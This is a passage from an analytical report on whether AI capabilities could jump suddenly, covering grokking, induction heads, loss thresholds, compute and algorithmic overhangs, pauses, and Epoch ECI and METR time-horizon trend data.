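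The metric critique explains much of why abilities seem to appear suddenly, but some of the jumps still matter in practice. A user who needs a 20-digit account number gets little benefit from 19 correct digits. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on an all-or-nothing score but grows smoothly on a finer one. The finer score is better for forecasting because it gives warning, though the strict score may better reflect the product's value to a customer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

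### Grokking

Some changes are sudden even on a smooth metric. The clearest example is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. Power, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2022) described it in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on tables of arithmetic such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. They gave the network half of the table and tested whether it could fill in the rest.

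The model got nearly all the training examples right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half of the data, which was held out from training, it showed very little sign of learning until about 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to become nearly perfect. Anyone who had stopped at 50,000 steps would have thought it could only memorise. The rise in accuracy took up most of the run, but it looks abrupt on the usual chart partly because the time axis is logarithmic.

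Nanda, Chan, Lieberum and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a similar network added numbers modulo 113. It had learned a correct general method, which was to turn each number into a rotation and combine the rotations. The network memorised its training examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data. It then built the general method gradually until about pass 9,400, while its performance on new examples remained poor. That performance improved suddenly over the next few thousand passes, as the network discarded what it had memorised.

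This is close to Yudkowsky's picture on a small scale, since a simple rule replaced many shallow patterns and worked on cases the network had never seen. But the rule covered only one kind of sum. Measurements of the network's interior would have given early warning, but Nanda and colleagues could design them only after they knew which method to look for. That would seriously limit anyone trying to spot an unfamiliar ability in a much larger model.

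### Induction heads

Induction heads are a broader example, and they form in real language models. An induction head is a small mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it then will follow again. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" once, an induction head helps the model predict "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears. This helps with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the input text without further training.

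*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), from Anthropic, followed many language models through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a short window early on, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and their overall loss showed a visible bump. No planned change in the training settings coincided with the window, and small models trained on different data went through the same change. For a model trained on ten trillion tokens, a window of that length would be one four-thousandth of training.

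The Anthropic researchers also compared predictions for the opening of a Harry Potter book before and after the change. The models became better at predicting tokens that repeated an earlier sequence, but worse when a familiar token was followed by a different token than before.

Later experiments help explain why the change is so quick. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small transformer that had to learn labels from examples in its input. As its induction heads formed, its loss suddenly fell almost to zero and its accuracy reached 99.99%. In the paper's explanation, the jump happened because several parts work only in combination. Steady improvement in such parts can produce a late, steep rise in the whole. For example, if performance is the product of three parts' quality, it is 12.5% of its maximum when each part is at 50%, and 73% when each is at 90%.

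Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a minimal version of the task in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They found that the time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input's length, so an input twice as long takes about four times as much training. They could describe the head's appearance with only three quantities, although the network has many more adjustable numbers.

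Induction heads are the best example of a widely useful mechanism that forms suddenly, since repeated patterns occur in every subject. But they improve ability much less than the argument for a universality threshold requires, because small models formed them without becoming competent at chemistry or engineering.

### When a model needs enough layers or a low enough loss

Size can also set a strict limit on what a model can do in one pass. Wei and colleagues suggested that a problem with a chain of dependent steps might need a model with a matching number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a task where a transformer must follow a chain of references to find an answer. At a given difficulty, a model with too few layers cannot solve the task, however long it trains. The paper offers this as a strong counterargument to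 the claim that emergence is a mirage.

It does refute the strongest version of that claim. But harder versions of the problem need more layers, so a growing model would pass a series of limits instead of one. A model that writes down its intermediate results can also use several passes when one is not enough. This kind of limit is therefore unlikely to cause a single broad jump.

Du, Zeng, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by training loss instead of size. They trained models of up to 32 billion parameters on the same data. Models with the same loss did about equally well on a task, whether they were small and trained for longer or large and trained for less time. On exam questions and school mathematics, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose as it fell further. A loss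 of 2.2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens.

The threshold also appeared under the Brier score, so the metric critique does not explain it. This is stronger evidence of a real change than the charts of 2022. The change is also easier to predict, because researchers can train a small model for a long time to see roughly what a larger one will do at the same loss. They can do this only for losses that some model has already reached.

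At least part of the sudden improvement on exam questions in 57 subjects came from one narrow skill, answering multiple-choice questions. A model without that skill can score at chance even if it knows a good deal, so learning the skill might look like the broad jump that Soares has in mind. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) gave every model the same practice on relevant tasks before testing it. The apparent jumps gradually disappeared as the models practised.

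### Can smaller models predict what larger ones will do?

If sudden changes are common but predictable, they are less of a threat to the case for gradual progress. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an encouraging early result. The company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also predicted, from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. But on a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds instead of its result, larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

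Predictions for individual tasks have been less reliable since then. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing results and found that a simple trend fitted well in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are especially hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf, Miranda and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* The score depends on the probability the model assigns to the right answer and on the probabilities it assigns to the specific wrong answers offered. Suppose the right answer's probability rises from 10% to 20%, while a tempting wrong answer's rises from 15% to 25%. The model still gets the question wrong, even though the right answer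 has become more likely. A forecaster who tracked only the right answer's probability would wrongly expect the score to improve.

Whether a model gains an ability can also depend on luck in training. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained the same small models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks, each run either learned the general method or largely failed, with few results in between. Larger models had a steadily higher chance of success. If a developer trains only one model at each size, as is usual for expensive models, this steady rise can look like a sudden jump. The finding gives some support to both sides, because the chance of success rises smoothly but developers may still be surprised by what a single model can do.

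Fine-tuning, or giving a finished model extra training on a particular task, can reveal an ability early. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine (2024) found that fine-tuning makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They used this to forecast results for models with up to four times as much compute, which is about a year's warning for a developer that quadruples compute every year. But this method requires someone to have chosen the task beforehand, and Soares worries most about abilities that nobody was training for.

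### Sudden shifts during reinforcement learning

Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This is closer to the process Soares describes than learning to predict text is, because it selects for any method that succeeds at the task.

Khatri, Madaan, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that average performance followed a smooth S-shaped curve as they added compute. In a run that used 100,000 hours of processor time, they could predict later performance from earlier performance. This fits the optimisation argument well, because the developers were selecting for average performance.

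Individual skills, by contrast, can improve abruptly. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on families of programming problems that it initially failed to solve even after many attempts. Reward stayed near zero for a long time and then climbed abruptly until the model solved almost all of them. Progress is slow at first because successes are rare. If a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and makes 1,000 attempts per training step, it gets one success every hundred steps. At a success rate of 1%, it gets ten in every step, and each success makes the next more likely. Sun and colleagues had to give partial credit at first to start this process.

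They also tested how far the new skills would spread, which is more relevant to whether a model can develop a core of general reasoning. The models did well on new problems from the same family and could combine skills they had learned, but they remained weak on problems that needed a different kind of solution. So the best example of a sudden shift in this kind of training was narrow, even though the model learned a method it could not find before.

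*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a possibly wider change, in which reinforcement learning that rewards exploration moves a model from carrying out procedures to planning its strategy. Planning is useful well beyond one family of programs. Researchers should watch this kind of shift most closely, but it would support Soares's argument only if the planning carried over abruptly to fields the model wasn't trained on.

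### Does a smooth loss rule out a broad jump?

People who expect gradual progress sometimes point out that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve. According to Wei and colleagues, researchers had followed such curves across more than seven orders of magnitude. But the loss is an average over billions of tokens, so it can hide a large change on a small share of them. Suppose a new skill matters for one token in 10,000 and cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 to 0.5. If the overall loss is 2, it falls by about 0.01%, which is too little to notice.

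In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark (2023) showed that a smooth loss curve can result from a model learning many separate skills, each of them suddenly, as long as it learns common skills before rare ones. A smooth loss curve is therefore almost no evidence against narrow abilities appearing suddenly.

A smooth loss curve is better evidence against the sudden appearance of broad abilities than of narrow ones. If a new ability lowered the loss on a tenth of all tokens by 0.5, the average loss would fall by 0.05, or 2.5%, and researchers would probably notice a break in the curve, as they did when induction heads formed. But a skill can be useful in many fields without affecting much ordinary text. Few sentences on the internet require the reader to design an experiment, so a large improvement at designing experiments might barely change the loss.

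Researchers have not observed any transition as broad and powerful as the argument for a universality threshold requires. In grokking, a model learns a general rule for one narrow task, while induction heads help with every subject but only a little. This is moderate evidence against a hidden core. It would be stronger if researchers had looked inside large models trained on long, varied tasks as carefully as they have inside small models doing arithmetic.

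Better error correction could also cause a broad jump in usefulness, even without a hidden core. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins the work. It will almost never finish a task of 1,000 steps. If it learns to catch and fix 90% of its mistakes, it will finish 37% of such tasks, and if it catches and fixes 99%, it will finish 90%. Noticing mistakes helps in law as much as in engineering, so many kinds of long task could become possible within a short time. Developers would have some warning if they tested shorter tasks, because fixing 90% of mistakes would already have raised success on 100-step tasks from 37% to 90%.

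## Could unused hardware or undiscovered methods cause a jump?

AI could also improve suddenly if a discovery let developers use resources they already have. Researchers call these unused resources an overhang. The worry is that an overhang can grow for years without affecting any test score, until one good idea lets developers use it to make AI more capable.

In the usual example, somebody finds an algorithm that matches current methods with a thousandth of the compute. Companies could benefit without building anything, because their existing data centres could give the algorithm a thousand times as much compute as it needs. Trained models can also have abilities that stay hidden until someone prompts them better or trains them a little further.

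Deployment overhang arises because training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it. A cluster of chips large enough to train a model can therefore run a great many copies as soon as training ends.

### How many copies could a training cluster run?

Leading companies rarely publish enough to calculate how many tokens a model could produce with the compute used to train it, but Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model released in 2024. Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A model of this type needs roughly two operations per parameter to produce a token, or 8.1 × 10¹¹ for Llama. The training compute could therefore produce about 47 trillion tokens, three times as many as the model was trained on.

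Meta used up to 16,384 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate the cluster could produce 8.1 million tokens a second. If each copy writes ten tokens a second, about three times as fast as a person talks, the cluster could run about 810,000 copies at once.

This is an upper limit. Chips are usually less efficient at producing text than at training, largely because they wait for data from memory. Models that reason before answering also write far more for the same task. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that extended thinking made Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. The table corrects for both, assuming chips are a fifth as efficient at producing text as at training.

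| Assumption | Copies, or the equivalent |
|---|---|
| Chips as efficient as in training | 810,000 |
| Chips a fifth as efficient | 160,000 |
| Also 20 times as many tokens per task | 8,000 |

Even 8,000 copies that never stopped would work as many hours as 34,000 people working 40 hours a week. The number of copies also grows with the size of the cluster. If developers split extra compute evenly between larger models and more training text, a cluster four times as large trains a model with twice the parameters and can run twice as many copies of it.

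### Why cheap gains should already be gone

These figures show how quickly a new model could spread, but not how much better it would be than the one it replaced, which was already running on the company's other chips. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that spends half its compute on making AI more capable, 5% on safety research and the remaining 45% on customers. If it moved all the capability research compute to customers, it could run about 2.1 times as many copies, assuming each needed the same compute as before. If each copy were also 20% more productive, total output would rise to about two and a half times its previous level. That is a large gain for one day, but much smaller than the gain from adding 810,000 workers where there were none.

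AI Impacts applies similar reasoning to hardware in general. If extra chips brought outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous numbers of them by the time AI reached any given level of ability. Hardware could then cause a jump only if using more of it suddenly became profitable, for example because somebody had found a new algorithm.

In a well-funded field, people should also find most ways to draw out a model's latent ability soon after they become possible, because a prompt or a short round of extra training that greatly improved a model would be worth a lot of money. This argument is weaker for methods that nobody knows how to look for, or whose early versions make no money.

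### Byrnes's undiscovered method

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, made the strongest case in 2025 that an undiscovered method could cause a jump. He thinks large language models will never lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost everything. He expects superintelligence to come from a different method, more like the one the brain uses. He thinks a small group could take this method from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence within two years.

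Byrnes cites the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as evidence that such a method exists. It has a broadly uniform structure, its design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and it allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets without any redesign. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about the cortex, and none has led to a program that can do what it does. Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

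He also expects it to need little compute. His guess is that training a human-level system from scratch would take about a thousandth of the compute companies were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI probably trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta's Llama cluster could do a thousandth of that in 51 minutes. Byrnes also describes a "neuroscience overhang" of some 100,000 papers, which people could draw on for the details once they understood the brain's method in outline.

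According to the economic argument, somebody will sell a slightly worse version first. Byrnes answers that this version would look useless. Language models become useful early because they imitate what people have written, whereas a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go. Until it was nearly finished, it would do little that language models couldn't already do, so it would attract few customers or investors. Byrnes guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in the *AI 2027* scenario.

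In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky compared this kind of precursor to the precursor of the first nuclear reactor. A pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction existed only about an hour before the reactor did, and it produced hardly any net power.

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His counterexamples are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He adds that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize, and that its proof might be simple.

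None of these examples closely matches AI. Few people were working on suitcases or baseball bats, and as Byrnes notes, nobody could produce chain reactions until the physics behind them was understood. A million dollars is also very little compared with what companies spend on AI. A better argument for his view is that most of this spending goes to language models, so counting it as investment in every possible kind of AI would repeat the mistake that AlphaGo exposed.

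### Would a weaker version come first?

Ryan Greenblatt disputed Byrnes's claim that the new method would do nothing useful until it was almost complete. He expects developers to combine early versions with language models, or to train them partly by imitation, which would make these versions part of the existing trend. He also expects early versions to be very inefficient. He thinks somebody will use a huge cluster to train a system that can automate large parts of AI research, and that this will happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

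Byrnes's comparison with AlphaZero gives Greenblatt some support. Greenblatt estimates that a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times as much compute to get from skilled human play to far beyond the best human. If developers' compute quadrupled each year, that increase would take between two and a half and four years. He also points out that someone could explain the core of a modern language model in 30 pages, although today's models took many years of research.

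But existing hardware weakens the claim that inefficiency would slow progress. If the first working version needs a thousand times as much compute as Byrnes expects the finished one to need, it would need about as much as GPT-4 took to train, which Meta's cluster could supply in five weeks. Getting access to such a cluster might be harder for the developers. Greenblatt accepts that scaling up could be fast with so many data centres available, but thinks the time needed to improve the algorithm matters more.

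Another commenter argued that evolution works in small steps, so the brain's method must consist of many parts, perhaps 20, that are each useful alone. Discovering them one by one could take a long time. Someone else replied that engineers developed the steam engine gradually too, but a person copying a finished engine part by part might have nothing that worked until the last part was in place. Byrnes answered that the parts may all be useful to an animal without making an AI impressive.

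Byrnes gives good reasons to think a better learning method exists. His weakest claim is that so little work would remain once the method started to impress people, and he presents this as a guess. Even if the method is simple, getting it to work well could take years. He thinks the new method is probably 5 to 25 years away, so smooth progress in language models until then would not refute him.

### Reasoning models as a test

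A milder version of what Byrnes describes may already have happened. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, the first of the reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The company used reinforcement learning to improve this reasoning. Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably based on GPT-4o and that reasoning training added less than 20% to the compute.

Epoch AI estimated the gain by working out how scores rose with training compute across the GPT series, then calculating how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On difficult science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across several tests and models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central figure of about ten. The data are sparse, and outsiders can't be sure which models share the same base.

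A tenfold gain for less than 20% more training compute looks like latent ability that a new method released. Training compute usually grows fourfold a year, so developers would have needed about twenty months to increase it tenfold. Because software also improves steadily, the gain amounted to less than twenty months of normal progress. That is a large step for the AI industry, but far short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* notes that progress on the ECI sped up at roughly the same time.

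Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain to reasoning training and half to the extra thinking, which customers pay for every time they use the model. If the total gain is tenfold, each half is worth about a factor of three. Reasoning models did better on most of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, but essentially no better on about a tenth of them. There was also little sign of improvement in creative writing or in guessing where a photograph was taken.

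Rivals caught up quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says DeepSeek seemed to match o1 within months while using less training compute. OpenAI's lead was brief partly because competitors could apply the same idea to strong models they already had.

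The fastest growth could not last either. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for reasoning training on o3 as on its predecessor, o1. At that pace, reasoning training would use as much compute as the largest training runs within perhaps a year, and could then grow only as fast as compute in general. A company that starts by using 1% of its training compute on a new method can increase that share tenfold only twice. OpenAI still benefited considerably from this room for growth. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that the company used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on further training of a smaller model.

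Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* treats reasoning models as continuous with earlier innovations, which seems right if the question is whether they broke the long-run trend. But their history gives less reason to think that a well-funded field finds easy gains quickly. By 2022 researchers knew that large models solve word problems better when they reason in steps, yet o1 came more than two years later. Earlier models may have succeeded too rarely for reinforcement learning to work well. If not, the field left one of its most valuable improvements unused for about two years.

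### How much algorithmic progress depends on scale?

The gains from past methods suggest how large a jump a new one could cause. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of this gain by removing improvements from small models and measuring how much extra compute the models then needed.

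Most of the improvements individually gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the measured gains together predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements gave only 7.9-fold when combined. The researchers found that most of the remaining progress came from two changes that help more as compute grows. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

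Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 2023 levels of compute and could explain a total gain of 3,360 times. The two changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The researchers conclude that algorithmic progress has been less smooth than an exponential curve, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture.

This also means a discovery causes a larger jump if it comes late. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2017 levels of compute, a modern transformer would have been about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM. Computing budgets were growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, so this gain was equivalent to about three years of growth. At 2023 levels, even an early transformer would have been about 352 times as efficient, equivalent to more than four years of growth. If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023, its inventors could have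 got the larger gain at once on existing clusters.

The estimates for 2023 are shaky because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the estimates extend the results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. It thinks better training data explains much of the progress, and guesses that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes is more sceptical. He rejects claims of exponential gains in training efficiency, and attributes part of the apparent progress to better data and to tuning for particular hardware, which can yield only limited gains.

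Estimates are higher still for developers catching up to a level that someone else has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the compute needed for this halves about every two months. One commenter thought this too high because newer models are more likely to have trained for the tests or seen the questions, but agreed that the common estimate of threefold progress a year is too low. Followers can also train a small model on a larger one's output. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's ability for 3% of the training compute. This method needs a better model to copy, so it can't make the best model much better, but it can quickly increase the number of people who have one nearly as good.

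### Would a pause build an overhang?

Some people oppose a pause in AI training because of hardware overhang. If developers stop training while factories keep making chips, they will have far more compute when the pause ends and could make up for the lost progress very quickly. Gan cites a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff afterwards. Bostrom also lists this overhang among the ways a pause could backfire.

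Gan's model shows how large the effect might be. It assumes that compute quadruples every year and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. Without a pause, a laboratory takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI better than top experts at virtually everything. Research accumulated by month *t* is then proportional to 2^(*t*/12) − 1, which reaches 1.83 at 18 months. Pausing research for the first 12 months loses 1 unit, so the laboratory finishes when 2^(*t*/12) − 1 reaches 2.83, after about 23 months. The year's pause therefore delays the finish by only five months, because the laboratory does the same research in 11 months instead of 18 once it resumes.

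An early pause still reduces risk in this model, even if nobody learns anything about safety during it, because the laboratory spends less time with its most dangerous systems. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points from an assumed 75%. A pause that starts after about month 13 increases the risk. Gan notes that the result assumes that the danger of each advance grows only in proportion to its speed. The result is therefore a weak answer to the overhang worry, since people who fear rapid catch-up generally think that faster progress is harder to control.

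A better reply is that the laboratory doesn't have to catch up. After a year's pause, it could follow its original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and Gan suggests using the rest for safety research. Keeping to that schedule would require rules on development after the pause, which governments may find harder to enforce than the pause itself.

The stock of chips might also grow more slowly than the model assumes. Gan takes the growth of compute as given, but companies would have less reason to buy chips if they couldn't train new models on them. They would still have some reason, since customers would pay to use existing models. New algorithms might also accumulate more slowly. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the value of the largest improvements appears only at scale, researchers without large training runs would have trouble finding them.

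A pause by one company or country creates a different problem, because its rivals keep using their chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this case. If the leader pauses alone, a follower who started six months behind overtakes it after about 12 months. This figure largely reflects the assumption that the follower needs a year to catch up.

If Byrnes is right, even a worldwide pause on large training runs could leave the most dangerous research unaffected. He expects the next method to come from people experimenting with small models on ordinary hardware, and thinks governments are very unlikely to regulate such experiments. The researchers could keep looking for the method throughout the pause, while the supply of chips that could run it kept growing.

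## How smooth has measured AI progress been since 2020?

If thresholds or overhangs had already made AI progress jump, the jumps should show in test scores. Those scores are hard to follow over several years because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The best models then score too close to full marks for the test to distinguish them. Two measures cover a longer period. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete.

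### How the ECI compares models that took different tests

A model from 2023 and a model from 2026 have usually taken few of the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, addresses this with a method similar to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. If an old model took tests A and B and a new one took B and C, their results on B help place all three tests on the same scale.

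In this method each model has a capability *C*, and each test has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))), so a model is expected to score 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult tests, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles).

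| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | 35 | 13 |

Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the scores alone, without using release dates or compute. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two models have no error bars, and every other model's error bars show the uncertainty in its position relative to them. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

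ECI values are meaningful only in comparison with each other. Epoch AI intends a gain of ten points to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It warns that developers can tune a model for particular tests, and that a very specialised model may score low despite being excellent in its own field. Values also change as new results come in. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scores 154.0 in one edition of the data and 153.1 in another, a difference equal to more than three weeks of recent progress.

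### The best models since GPT-4

The table shows some of the models that held the record when they came out, from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
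| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, each raised the record by more than six points. No other new record in this data, including those left out of the table, added more than about three.

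By AI Impacts' test for a discontinuity, o1-mini was about two years ahead of the earlier trend. The record rose by 3.8 points in the 464 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 3.0 points a year. At that rate it would have reached 130.7 by 12 September 2024, but o1-mini scored 136.6, which is 5.9 points higher. (An earlier edition of the data puts GPT-4 at 125.8, which makes the old rate 3.3 points a year and the lead 1.8 years.) A ten-year discontinuity would have required about 30 extra points, more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. At 15 points a year, roughly the rate since 2024, o1-mini was only 0.2 years ahead of trend.

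The two-year figure is fragile because it depends on GPT-4's uncertain score. If that score is at the bottom of its interval, the old rate becomes 7.3 points a year and o1-mini is about eight months early. If it is at the top, there was no progress before June 2024, so any gain would count as infinitely many years of progress. The figure is also measured from a lull, since the record rose by only 0.3 points in almost a year after GPT-4.

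Epoch AI fits its own line through ten record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and gets a slope of about 6 points a year. o1-mini fell within the line's 90% prediction band for mid-September 2024, which runs from about 127 to 138. The full o1 scored 142.7 in December, above the band's upper limit of about 139, and was about 1.3 years ahead of the line. Measured against the slower rate of 3.0 points a year, it was 3.7 years ahead. Something clearly changed in late 2024, but by any of these calculations the change amounted to well under ten years of progress.

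### The acceleration of 2024

The best ECI score also kept rising faster afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that its growth increased by 90% in April 2024, to about 15 points a year, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. With data to September 2026, Epoch AI puts ECI growth at 14 points a year for reasoning models, more than twice the 6 points for the earlier kind. The two ECI comparisons divide the history differently, and the earlier one also includes models from before 2023.

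The April 2024 date for the acceleration is uncertain. OpenAI did not preview o1 until September, so reasoning models can't have caused an acceleration that began in April. Epoch AI notes that its method fits a single breakpoint, whereas a real acceleration might be more gradual. A few good models in the spring of 2024 could also move the best-fitting date by months.

GPT-4 may have been as large a step as the reasoning models. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, its cheaper predecessor, scores 113.0 on Epoch AI's ECI, 13 points below GPT-4, though the interval for that score runs from 105 to 118. If the ECI was then growing by about 8 points a year, as the 90% acceleration implies, 13 points would be about 20 months of progress. OpenAI released its first GPT-3.5 models a year before GPT-4. It released ChatGPT, which used a later GPT-3.5 model, less than four months before GPT-4. GPT-4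 therefore arrived perhaps eight to sixteen months earlier than it would have at that growth rate.

Since progress accelerated, the record score has stayed close to the new, steeper trend line. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives OpenAI's latest flagship a score of 167. The line fitted to models up to June reaches 165.3 on the day OpenAI began releasing Astra, with a prediction band from 162 to 171, so Astra was about six weeks ahead of the trend.

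METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured by an index of benchmark scores that the company uses. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

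Public scores partly support a speed-up. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's best model gained about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, then about 22 points a year up to Fable 5 in June 2026. But Claude Opus 5, released six weeks later, scored slightly lower than Fable 5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, the model family that includes Fable, with progress otherwise continuing at the same rate. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, but outsiders can't check. Charts of public scores have this weakness in general because they record when companies release models, not when they build them. They also don't show how much of the speed-up came from AI doing AI research.

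### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's measure is in units of time, which are more natural than the ECI's. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

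Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and its odds of success halve each time task length doubles. Its odds on 15-minute tasks are four to one, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. It succeeds on only 20% of four-hour tasks. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean anyone can rely on the model for an hour's work. It also doesn't measure how long the model itself takes.

The GPT-3 figure below comes from the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025). The figures for GPT-4 through Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a larger set of tasks, and the last two come from METR's later measurements.

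| Model | Release date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | about 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
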